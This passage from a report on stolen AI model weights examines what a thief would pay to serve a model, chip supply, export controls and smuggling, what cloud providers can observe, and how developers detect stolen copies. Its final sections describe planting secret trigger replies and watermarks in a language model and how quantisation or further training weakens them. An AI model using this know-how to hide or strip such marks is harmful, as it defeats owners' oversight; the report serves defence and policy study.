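More importantly, an operator with only a handful of users wouldn't rent 72 chips, because K2.6 fits on eight, which cost a ninth as much. Each answer takes longer, but the same traffic keeps the smaller machine about nine times as busy, so each token costs about a ninth as much. A small operator therefore pays much less extra per token than the table suggests, at least for a model of this size. The machine still needs enough memory to hold the model, so a model several times larger than K3 would need a large part of a rack even for one user.

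Epoch AI's estimate also assumes that the operator uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This reduces how often the chips have to read the large model's weights. Epoch AI estimates a gain in total output of 1.6 to 2 times. Erdil calculates a similar gain for two of Meta's Llama models and concludes that companies without the technique would find it hard to compete on speed or price.

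The draft model has to use the same tokeniser as the large model and predict its tokens well. Some developers build the draft component into the large model, so the thief gets it with the weights. If it was a separate file that the thief didn't take, the operator has to train a replacement or pay up to twice as much per token.

### The cost of a million tokens

Utilisation is the share of a server's capacity that does useful work. It turns the rack's output into a price:

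**cost per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full use × utilisation)**

At 400,000 tokens per second, a rack produces 1.44 billion output tokens per hour. If each chip costs $3 per hour, the rack costs $216 per hour, and a million output tokens cost $0.15 at full utilisation. That includes processing the 8,000 input tokens that come with every 1,000 output tokens. At 1% utilisation, a million output tokens cost $15.

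Renting a chip now costs about three times as much as in this example. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200, from the same generation as the GB200, at $9.52 per hour on 28 November and the B300 at $10.85. *Instance Pricing*, from the cloud company CoreWeave, lists four GB200 chips at $42 per hour, or $10.50 each.

| Utilisation | Output tokens per day | Cost per million at $3 per chip-hour | Cost per million at $9.52 per chip-hour |
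|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34.6 billion | $0.15 | $0.48 |
| 50% | 17.3 billion | $0.30 | $0.95 |
| 10% | 3.5 billion | $1.50 | $4.76 |
| 1% | 0.35 billion | $15.00 | $47.60 |

These rents may not last. The Information reported in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* that a surplus of chips suddenly appeared in the weeks before the end of November. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during the year, so an operator's margin can change quickly even if the operation stays the same.

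At today's rents, an operator of a model like K2.6 can match RAND's estimate of $5 per million tokens by keeping the rack about 10% busy. RAND's figure was about right for the models of its time. Erdil calculates that GPT-4 costs $4.53 per million tokens to run, assuming 100 H100 chips at $2 per hour each, 213 requests at a time, and the architecture described in an unofficial report.

Moonshot charged $4.00 per million output tokens for K2.6 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that price, an operator paying $9.52 per chip-hour would cover the rent at about 12% utilisation, or somewhat less because customers also pay for input tokens. But Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells K2.6 at close to cost. If so, even Moonshot, which developed the model, has costs about eight times the ideal $0.48 per million output tokens. Idle chips, longer prompts, staff and less efficient hardware could contribute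 to the difference, and a thief would face the same problems.

OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, 7.5 times the price of K2.6. But GPT-5.5 is probably also much larger and more expensive to run, so its higher price may not make it easier to undercut. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of the price as gross margin. If that is right, an operator who stole such a model and charged the same price would lose money once its cost per token was more than twice OpenAI's, as would happen if it ran similar chips at less than half of OpenAI's utilisation.

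Longer prompts also raise the cost. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce with K2.6 at three prompt lengths. The total was 20 billion per second with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. With 128,000 tokens of input, output costs roughly $19 per million tokens at today's rents on a fully used rack, about 40 times as much as with 8,000. This probably overstates the cost for programming agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new. Agents send long conversations over and over, and the server can keep most of the KV cache from one turn to the next.

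### What a quiet server costs

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how low traffic affects the cost per token. Patil sent requests at different rates to a cloud machine with two H100 chips and a list price of $13.96 per hour. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. With Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, a million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second. Patil points out that at the slower rate, Mixtral cost more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far better model.

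At one request per second, or 86,400 a day, the operator paid 17.5 times the cost of a busy server, even though many small businesses would be glad to have that much traffic. For the other models and settings that Patil tried, the cost at this rate was up to 36 times that of a busy server.

The tests used small models and artificial prompts, so the exact ratios won't apply to a model with a trillion parameters. But any model has the same problem, because the rent stays fixed when output falls. On older A100 chips, which are cheaper and slower, the difference between quiet and busy periods was smaller, at 7 to 11 times. An operator with few customers may therefore do better with old chips than with the fastest ones, if the model fits on them.

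Low utilisation is easy to overlook when estimating costs. Over 90% of the public cost calculators that Patil surveyed take only a model's name and a number of tokens as inputs, and published analyses use an assumed utilisation of 80% or 100%. The chip's own usage meter doesn't help either, because it measures how much of the time the chip is doing anything at all, so it can read high when the chip is serving a single request.

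A larger model is very expensive to run for a single user. Eight B300s serving one K3 user at the 113 tokens per second that SGLang reached would produce about 400,000 tokens an hour. At current rents, that hour would cost $87, or more than $200 per million tokens.

### DeepSeek's published figures

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the cost of serving its V3 and R1 models for one day, which offers a rare check on these calculations. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day.

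DeepSeek reported that the servers processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. Dividing the day's rent by the output gives $0.52 per million output tokens, very close to the $0.48 for K2.6 on a full rack today. The match is partly luck, because DeepSeek ran a different model on older, cheaper chips and processed less input per output token. Still, DeepSeek's result shows that a large operator can get costs this low with real users.

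It did so with very large batches. The Decoder reports that a server in the decode stage produced about 14,800 tokens per second, while each user received 20 to 22. Each server was therefore generating about 700 answers at once, and the whole system more than 90,000.

DeepSeek also accepted slow answers in return for low costs. Erdil calculates that the best set-up for selling DeepSeek-V3 would use 54 H100 chips, give each user 116 tokens per second and cost $1.10 per million tokens, which is about five times as fast as DeepSeek's own service and twice as expensive. Customers care a lot about speed. To match the prices and speeds that companies offered, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token delivered twice as fast is worth eight times as much. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the same research, explains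 that about 10 tokens per second, or human reading speed, was good enough until models began to reason at length and work as agents. An operator that fills its servers by serving everyone slowly may have to charge much less.

The most quoted number from DeepSeek's disclosure is its theoretical profit. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* gives the daily revenue as $562,027, which is 545% more than the cost of the chips. But DeepSeek calculated this revenue as if every token had been sold at R1's full rate, which was $2.19 per million output tokens. It actually earned much less, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got discounts at night.

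DeepSeek's cost figure is also incomplete, because it covers only chip rental for the hours when the chips were serving users. At night, when demand dropped, the company moved servers to research and training. At peak demand, it needed 278 servers. An operator with no other work for its chips would have had to pay for all 278 around the clock, at a cost of nearly $107,000, or 23% more for the same tokens.

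### Staff, breakdowns and quiet hours

A thief's business would be much smaller than DeepSeek's, so its fixed costs per token would be higher. A hypothetical service might run a model like K2.6 on 32 B300 chips in four servers, the size that Umans recommends as the basic unit for K3. We assume that each chip is as productive as one in Epoch AI's full rack, which is generous for separate servers.

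At $10.85 per chip-hour, the chips cost about $8,300 a day. At full use they would produce 15.4 billion output tokens a day, at $0.54 per million. Then the other costs come in:

- **Staff.** Six people at $250,000 a year each add about $4,100 a day, which brings the total to $12,400. The same six people would have added less than 5% to DeepSeek's costs.
- **Breakdowns.** If the operator keeps one of the four servers in reserve so that the service can survive a fault, the most it can sell is 11.5 billion tokens a day.
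- **Quiet hours.** Demand varies over the day, and the operator needs enough chips for the busiest hour. If average demand is half of the peak, sales are at most 5.8 billion tokens.

The cost is now about $2.16 per million tokens, four times the original figure, for a service with as many customers as it can handle. If the service sold 1 billion tokens a day, the cost would be over $12 per million. The salaries and the pattern of demand are assumptions, but no plausible values would remove the increase.

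An operator could rent chips for less by signing a long-term contract or using spare capacity that the supplier can take back at any time. Patil estimates that these options cost 30–70% of the list price. But a long contract commits the operator to paying through months when it may have few customers, and spare capacity makes the service less reliable.

### How much traffic an operator needs

To break even on costs of $12,400 a day at $4 per million output tokens, the hypothetical service has to sell 3.1 billion output tokens every day. If answers average 1,000 tokens, that is 3.1 million requests a day, or 36 per second. If a typical customer makes 20 requests a day, the operator needs about 155,000 daily customers. Charging for input as well would reduce that number, perhaps by a third to roughly 100,000, if input made up as large a share of revenue as in DeepSeek's theoretical figures.

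Attracting enough traffic is therefore a bigger obstacle than the cost per token. Any company that rents the same chips can get the same low cost, but only if its customers keep the chips busy. Charging more for a better model would reduce the traffic needed, but a better model would probably also cost more to run.

A company that uses a stolen model in-house could reach low costs with a few dozen or a few hundred heavy users, as long as their agents keep working through the night. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some of its software engineers up to $300 worth of tokens per day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from K2.6 when each request has 25,000 input tokens. At that rate, fewer than 50 engineers could keep an eight-chip server fully busy. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees average about 1 million output tokens a day, so keeping the same server busy would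 take a little over 1,000 of them.

Some work doesn't need live users. An intelligence agency with millions of intercepted messages to translate, or a company that wants artificial training data for its own models, can queue the whole job and run full batches until it is finished. Either would pay close to the minimum price per token, even with no customers.

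## Getting enough chips, and what suppliers can see

The costs in the previous section apply only if the operator can get chips at the market price. Many other buyers want the same chips, and US law bars some operators from getting the best ones. The supplier also learns something about the customer.

### Demand and supply

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows about 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand almost triples each year relative to capacity. If demand used a tenth of capacity today, it would use all of it in just over two years.

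The supply estimate is based on the total arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips. Their total memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but in the long run the slower-growing of the two sets the limit. Growth may already be below 3.4-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this continues, total capacity will eventually grow no faster than that.

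The demand estimate is weaker. It comes from Google's published token counts and an outside estimate for all companies combined, both of which grew about tenfold in a year. But outsiders don't know how large the models behind those tokens are. A small model that summarises search results needs far less computation per token than K2.6. If small models account for most of the growth, demand for chips has grown much less than tenfold. Prices and efficiency also changed over the period.

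Whether there are enough chips depends heavily on what people use them for. Epoch AI estimates that the world uses about 5 billion tokens per second, counting both input and output. The GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could handle all of that running K2.6 if the prompts were short or medium-length. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the same chips could produce only 500 million output tokens per second. Software engineers alone could want between 200 million and 4 billion per second if everyone who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple.

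There are other signs of a shortage. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas during peak hours. In an April 2026 report, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party noted that all three major makers of the fast memory in AI chips expected demand to exceed supply in 2026. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta reportedly asked one of them, Micron, for as much memory as it could deliver, at any price. But a surplus of chips in November 2026 suggests that the shortage comes and goes.

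For a newcomer, the total supply of chips matters less than how many are still available. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) Most of the rest belong to companies that don't rent out chips or are set aside for the leading US developers.

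The 32 B300s that Umans recommends for a K3-sized service equal roughly 80 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or less than a hundred-thousandth of the rentable supply. Some provider will nearly always have that many available. In a shortage, a small operator mainly faces higher prices and worse terms. Unlike large customers, whose contracts fix their price and reserve their chips, a newcomer pays the current rate and may be unable to expand when customers arrive.

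### Where the chips could come from

An operator can buy chips for its own data centre, rent them from a cloud company, buy smuggled ones or use hijacked servers. The delays in the table below are rough judgements because suppliers' terms vary a lot.

| Source | Scale | Price | Delay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre | As much as the owner can pay for | About $69,000 per chip, up front | Months | The seller knows the buyer but doesn't see what the chips run |
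| Cloud rental | A few chips to tens of thousands | About $10 per chip-hour | Hours to months | The provider has identity, payment and usage records |
| Smuggled chips | Known cases range from millions to billions of dollars | Purchase price plus the intermediaries' share | Months, and the chips may never arrive | Sellers, shippers, customs and prosecutors |
| Hijacked servers | Usually few suitable machines | Free to the hijacker | Short, but access can end at any time | The owner sees the load and the bill |

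The purchase price comes from a deal in Malaysia that the House Select Committee on the CCP describes. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly used a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200 chips there, in a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion. That is at least $69,000 per chip, or about ten months' rent at $9.52 per hour. Owning chips is therefore cheaper than renting for anyone who keeps them busy for well over a year, even after paying for electricity and staff. But buying is risky for an operator that expects the developer or the police to close the business sooner, since it might not be able to resell the chips.

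Hijacked servers cost the thief nothing, but few are large enough to run a model like K3, and their owners watch them closely. An owner who loses the use of eight B300s loses almost $2,100 a day, at a rent of $10.85 per chip-hour. Someone with a batch of questions might finish before the owner notices, but a business can't promise its customers reliable service on a server it could lose without warning. Criminals also steal and sell access to cloud accounts, as "What thieves have done in practice" describes.

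### US export controls at the end of 2026

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rules cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200, B300 and GB200, but since January 2026 BIS has considered exports of the older H200 case by case.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions for an H200 licence. Total shipments to China can't exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US customers. The exporter must identify everyone who will use the chips, including remote users. The chips must also pass through a US testing laboratory so that the government can charge a 25% tariff. Researchers estimate that these terms would let Chinese buyers get just under a million H200s.

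The number of chips they get also depends on Beijing, which has reportedly required some buyers to purchase domestic chips as well. According to the House committee, China approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and reports indicated that more than 400,000 chips could reach the country's leading AI companies. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 TB of memory, which is enough for K2.6 at 4 bits but not for K3, which would need two servers.

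Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that position in 2014.

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will rent a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

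Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

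The rule sets a high threshold for a "large amount" of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), counted at one data centre or across linked ones. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By the specifications that Epoch AI uses, a GB200 rack does 720,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second:

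**720,000 × 4 = 2,880,000 TPP per rack, and 12,000,000 ÷ 2,880,000 ≈ 4.2 racks**

The threshold is therefore about 300 GB200 chips. At full use, and at Epoch AI's corrected speed, they could produce about 144 billion output tokens a day with K2.6, not far below the 168 billion that DeepSeek reported in early 2025. A service with 32 B300s would reach about a sixth of the threshold. The threshold makes sense for BIS's main aim of preventing the training of advanced models, which takes far more chips, but it does little to stop a company from running a model that somebody else has trained.

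In the November rule, BIS also formally removed the export-control category for certain leading models' weights, according to Morrison Foerster. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. Trade-secret law still applies to stealing weights.

### Chips that reach China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The true number is probably well above the documented one, but the size of the gap is guesswork. In June 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000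 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is hard to explain by ordinary errors, though it doesn't show which servers crossed the border.

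The criminal cases vary widely in size. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida property company as a front to send Nvidia chips to China, allegedly paid for by $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. By comparison, the 32 chips for a small service would cost about $2.2 million at the price of the Malaysian build-out. In another case, prosecutors say warehouse workers relabelled chips with an invented brand name and declared them as adapters. The largest indictment, from March 2026, accuses a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and using dummy machines to mislead auditors. All these figures come from the House committee's report.

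Chip makers have limited control over where their products go. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials also suspect it of smuggling. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Megaspeed then imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

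Grunewald concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the total. The first, a count of chips that includes smuggled and rented ones, is about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second, inferred from the tasks that China's AI companies carry out, is 2.8 million. Two colleagues made the estimates without sharing their numbers, but the one who made the second admits to a lot of guessing and warns that both could be wrong.

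Even 2.7 million is small by US standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips. That was less than any one of the largest US cloud companies owned, but it is still far more than one stolen model needs. Export controls can raise the price of chips in China and force companies there to choose between uses, but they can't keep a well-connected company from getting a few dozen chips.

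Nvidia has developed software that can report the country where a Blackwell chip is operating. Tang and Tran explain that early versions of these location checks are accurate to a few hundred miles, and that Nvidia's software can't switch a chip off. The software could help investigators find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't detect a stolen model running on a lawfully purchased chip in the right country.

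### Building a model and serving it

An essay published by the Asia Society argues that Chinese developers can build models but haven't solved the very different problem of serving them to the world. Its main example is Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu. After Z.ai released GLM 4.7 in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it had to limit new sign-ups for its programming product to 20% of the previous daily number. DeepSeek's service is also often poor. If the argument is right, it applies even more to a thief, who gets a finished model but no chips.

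Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a lasting chokepoint because smuggling is widespread, developers keep getting more from the same hardware, and smaller models are good enough for many uses. DeepSeek's published figures support the point about efficiency. The company served more than 90,000 requests at once with an average of about 1,800 chips, less than 0.3% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled.

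Serving a model also requires less advanced chips than training one. The House committee reports that Chinese companies train their best models on US chips abroad and use domestic chips mainly for simpler inference work. The Asia Society essay concedes that Chinese companies can serve customers worldwide without the newest chips if they have a great many decent ones.

On balance, the essay is right that chip supply limits operators who want to serve tens of millions of people, especially with agents that read long texts, and that stealing weights doesn't remove this limit. But Z.ai ran out of capacity because its product was popular, and a seller of stolen access would first have to become popular too. For an operator with a few dozen chips, keeping them in use is still harder than getting them.

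Efficiency gains don't clearly favour the thief. They make the stolen model cheaper to run, but they also lower costs for the developer and for everyone who sells access to free models. Better small models reduce what customers will pay for a large stolen one.

### What a cloud provider can see

An operator with its own data centre can keep its work private from suppliers once the chips arrive, but a customer who rents chips can't. Although cloud providers don't normally read what customers store or compute, they collect a lot of information through billing and maintenance. Tang and Tran point out that rented chips are in this respect easier to trace than exported ones, because the provider meters their use and can withdraw access at once.

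Identity and payment records are probably the most useful, since they concern the customer rather than the machine. The source of a payment can give a buyer away, as in a Los Angeles smuggling case where the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China instead of the supposed users of the chips. A property company that orders AI servers also warrants questions. But a registered company with a plausible business can pass such a check even if it belongs to someone else. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that both companies have Chinese owners.

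Suppliers can roughly infer what rented chips are being used for from the length of the rental and the pattern of load. A training run typically keeps a fixed group of chips busy day and night for weeks, then ends. A service that offers a model to the public runs indefinitely, and its load rises and falls with its customers' day. But running a long queue of documents through a model also produces a flat, high load, so the pattern doesn't always distinguish training from inference.

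Individual usage metrics can be misleading. Patil found that a chip's usage meter can read high even when the chip is serving only one request. Memory use is also a poor indicator of a model's size, because serving engines usually reserve most of the free memory for the KV cache when they start. A small model can appear to use as much of a server's memory as a large one.

Network traffic shows how much data goes in and out, when, and to which addresses, but encryption normally hides the content. Many short exchanges with outside addresses suggest a service, while training on several servers sends large amounts of data between them. A service's outside traffic is small. A full GB200 rack running K2.6 at 400,000 output tokens per second, with eight times as much input, handles only about 14 megabytes of text per second.

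The provider may also notice the weights arriving because the files are so large. K3's, for example, is 1.56 TB. A download of that size from a public site is easy to explain. A private upload is less common, but companies that have customized an open-weight model make them too.

Power draw measures how hard the chips are working. Chips use more power doing arithmetic than waiting for memory, so training and prompt processing tend to draw more power than generating answers. In a large training run, thousands of chips start and pause together, so the total power swings up and down more than it does for a service with many independent users.

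### Classifying the work

Researchers have tried to combine such measurements and use software to identify the work. In 2022, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published labelled records of processor, chip and memory use from its own computing cluster as a challenge for others. The challenge was meant to help run the cluster more efficiently. The labels give the type of neural network each job used, so a program trained on the records can learn to recognise a network's type from its resource use, but not who owns its weights.

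Most policy proposals address the simpler question of whether a customer uses enough computing power to train a leading model. Tang and Tran report that a working group at their institute discussed customers who split a training job among many small rentals. If a job can run on about ten clusters, a threshold has to be about ten times lower to catch it. Providers would then have to compare the timing, payments and identities of many accounts, and sometimes how each customer organises its work. Researchers, start-ups and other lawful customers would bear most of that scrutiny. Some members of the group replied that a well-chosen threshold would still affect only very expensive clusters.

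A threshold set for training does little to help a provider detect stolen weights, because even a substantial service can run separate copies of a model on separate servers or groups of servers and never needs one enormous cluster. A threshold low enough to include a 32-chip service would also include a great many ordinary businesses.

### Rules on checking customers

Banks have long had to verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". For cloud companies, the US has parts of such a system:

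| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 licence terms | Exporter identifies users, including remote ones | In force since January 2026 |
| November remote-access rule | Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories check who owns their customers | In force since 19 November, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extends export-control powers to cloud computing | Bill, passed by the House of Representatives |
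| Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily | Bill, introduced in June 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Requires security features that can detect diverted chips | Bill |

The November rule applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Tang and Tran's working group thought that conditions on exported chips were quite workable, but saw more complicated legal questions when a foreign customer uses a machine in the US. The Remote Access Security Act is an attempt to answer those questions. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act as a response to the same problem. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

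These measures cover the customer's ownership, the location of the chips and the amount of computing power. They don't require a provider to find out which model a customer runs or where the weights came from. A Chinese company that rents hundreds of chips should now attract attention whatever it does with them. The November rule doesn't cover a criminal group that rents 32 chips through a legitimate-looking European company, so a provider would catch it only through its own policies.

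### Why usage cannot prove theft

If a stolen model has the same architecture as K2.6, the chips read the same number of bytes and perform the same number of multiplications per token whichever set of weights they hold. The load, network traffic and power draw will be practically the same. The values of the weights differ, but the provider's meters don't measure them.

A stolen model would be somewhat easier for the provider to notice if its design were unusual. If a small company with no record of training models appeared to run one far larger than any published model, the provider would have good reason to ask about it. But the provider would have to infer the model's size from indirect signs, and the customer could have an unpublished model of its own.

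A hypothetical calculation shows how much such signs are worth. By Bayes' rule:

**odds of theft after a sign = odds before × (how common the sign is among thieves ÷ how common it is among others)**

As long as thefts are rare, a provider that cut off every suspicious customer would mostly cut off lawful ones. In an invented example, one in 5,000 of the large AI services on rented chips uses stolen weights. Seeing the load of a large AI service doesn't change the odds of theft, because all 5,000 produce it. If the customer's payments also come from an unrelated company, and this is 20 times as common among thieves as among others, the chance of theft rises to about 1 in 250. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 7%, so the customer would still very probably be innocent.

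A 7% chance is easily enough to justify a closer look. The provider can ask which model the customer runs, and a lawful operator of an open-weight model can answer and show where the file came from. The provider could also inspect the weights, if the contract allows this and the customer hasn't used confidential computing. That technology can protect a customer's data from the provider just as it protects a developer's weights. Outsiders such as the developer can't do either, but if the operator sells access to the public, they can buy it and test the model's answers.

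## Recognising a stolen model from its answers

An operator that sells access to a stolen model has to answer every paying customer. The developer can be one of them, and can compare the replies with those of its own copy. In *SoK*, a survey of such tests, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that the tests suit cases where a thief runs a stolen model as a closed service, because they need only questions and answers. Researchers call a pattern that reveals a model's origin a fingerprint.

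Comparing a suspect model's answers directly with the original's doesn't work well. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so even the original rarely gives the same long answer twice. The operator may also have quantised the weights, trained the model further or given it standing instructions about style. A useful test has to rely on a trait that survives these changes and that unrelated models don't share.

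### Secret trigger phrases

Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then type the passphrase into any service it suspects. The developer has to do this before the theft and keep the phrase secret. At Microsoft, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, worked out a full version of the idea:

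1. The developer prepares ten questions, which are either strings of random tokens or sensible questions that almost nobody would ask.
2. A cryptographic hash function, a formula whose results nobody can predict or steer, assigns each question one of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt".
3. A little further training teaches the model to begin its answer to each question with the assigned reply, while its other answers stay almost the same.
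4. The developer puts the ten questions to a suspected service and counts the expected replies. Two are enough for a match.

The hash is there to prevent false claims. Without it, a dishonest company could ask a rival's model ten odd questions, write down the replies and pretend to have planted them. The hash makes the questions determine the planted replies, so nobody can choose replies afterwards to match a model's output.

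Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models gave the expected reply less than once in 1,000 tries. If the rate were exactly one in 1,000, the two-out-of-ten rule would wrongly flag an unrelated model about 4.5 times in 100,000. The rule misses a marked copy less than once in 10,000 tests if the copy still gives each expected reply 90% of the time.

Storing the model at 8 bits per weight barely weakened the marks, reducing the probability of the expected reply by less than 2.5%. Further training weakened them more. After a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was trained on medical conversations, it usually took between one and eight rounds of questions to get two matches with 99% probability, but in one setting it took 25. The worst case for a related model was 270 rounds.

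Extra rounds also give an unrelated model more chances to match by accident. If each reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching, the two-match rule flags about 2% of unrelated models after 25 rounds and more than 70% after 270. A mark that takes hundreds of rounds to find is therefore weak evidence, unless the developer can show that accidental matches are much rarer than that.

### What three matches are worth

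Suppose that an unrelated model gives the expected reply to a secret prompt once in a thousand times. If the developer asks three such questions and gets three expected replies, the probability of an accident is:

**1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000**

This is right only if the developer asked exactly three questions. If it asked ten, any of 120 sets of three could have matched, and the probability of at least three accidental matches is about one in 8 million.

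The multiplication also assumes that matches are independent, so that one accidental match doesn't make another more likely. Ordinary questions often violate this assumption. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* points out that unrelated models may share public knowledge and so answer natural questions identically. Almost any good model would match on three questions about well-known facts.

Habits of style can have the same effect. Suppose one model in a thousand begins every answer with "Absolutely" and the others never do. If "Absolutely" is the expected reply to all three questions, a randomly chosen model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching on each. But a model that matches on one will match on all three, so the probability of three accidental matches is one in a thousand rather than one in a billion. Assigning different replies to different questions reduces this risk. Matches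 also stop being independent if the secret questions leak into public text that other companies train on.

A match is weaker evidence of theft when the developer also tests many innocent services. In the previous section's invented example, one in 5,000 large AI services uses stolen weights. If the developer put ten trigger questions to all 5,000, it should expect one true match and about 0.2 false ones, so each match would have about an 82% chance of being correct. A few more matching replies from the same service would remove most of the doubt.

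### A mark spread over many answers

A developer can also use a whole category of questions instead of a few secret ones. In the method of Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, the category is anything in French. A secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at every step. The developer trains the model to choose green tokens slightly more often when it answers a French question. Readers are unlikely to notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate:

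**z = (observed green share − p) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Here p is the green share expected by chance and n is the number of tokens. The full test also corrects for repetition. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the developer collects 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each. The green share in 200,000 tokens of unmarked text would normally be within about 0.2 percentage points of 50%. A share of 51% gives a z of about 9, which practically never happens by chance. The answers would cost 80 cents at the $4 per million output tokens that Moonshot charged for K2.6.

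The developer sets the false-alarm rate by choosing the threshold for z. A weakened watermark can still be detected, because a small excess of green tokens becomes clear over a long text.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They detected the mark in every test, including after 4-bit quantisation and after further training on French conversations, and never found it in the unmarked originals. Two older trigger methods did much worse. After further training on general or mathematical questions, each was fully reliable in only one of 18 combinations of model and training. After 4-bit quantisation, one still worked on all three models, while the other was reliable on only one.

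The newer methods clearly improve on the older ones, but 8 billion parameters is less than a hundredth of K2.6's size. A company that trained a stolen model much further than these researchers did might also weaken the marks more.

### Fingerprints from chosen questions

A developer that planted no identifying mark in its model before the theft can still look for patterns the model acquired in ordinary training. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) divide the work into choosing the questions, converting the answers into a form that can be compared, and deciding whether they are similar enough. They also tested a simple method, asking only questions that the original model gets wrong. Competent models tend to agree on right answers, so a shared mistake is better evidence of copying. This method did about as well as much more complicated ones, but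 the tests used image classifiers rather than language models.

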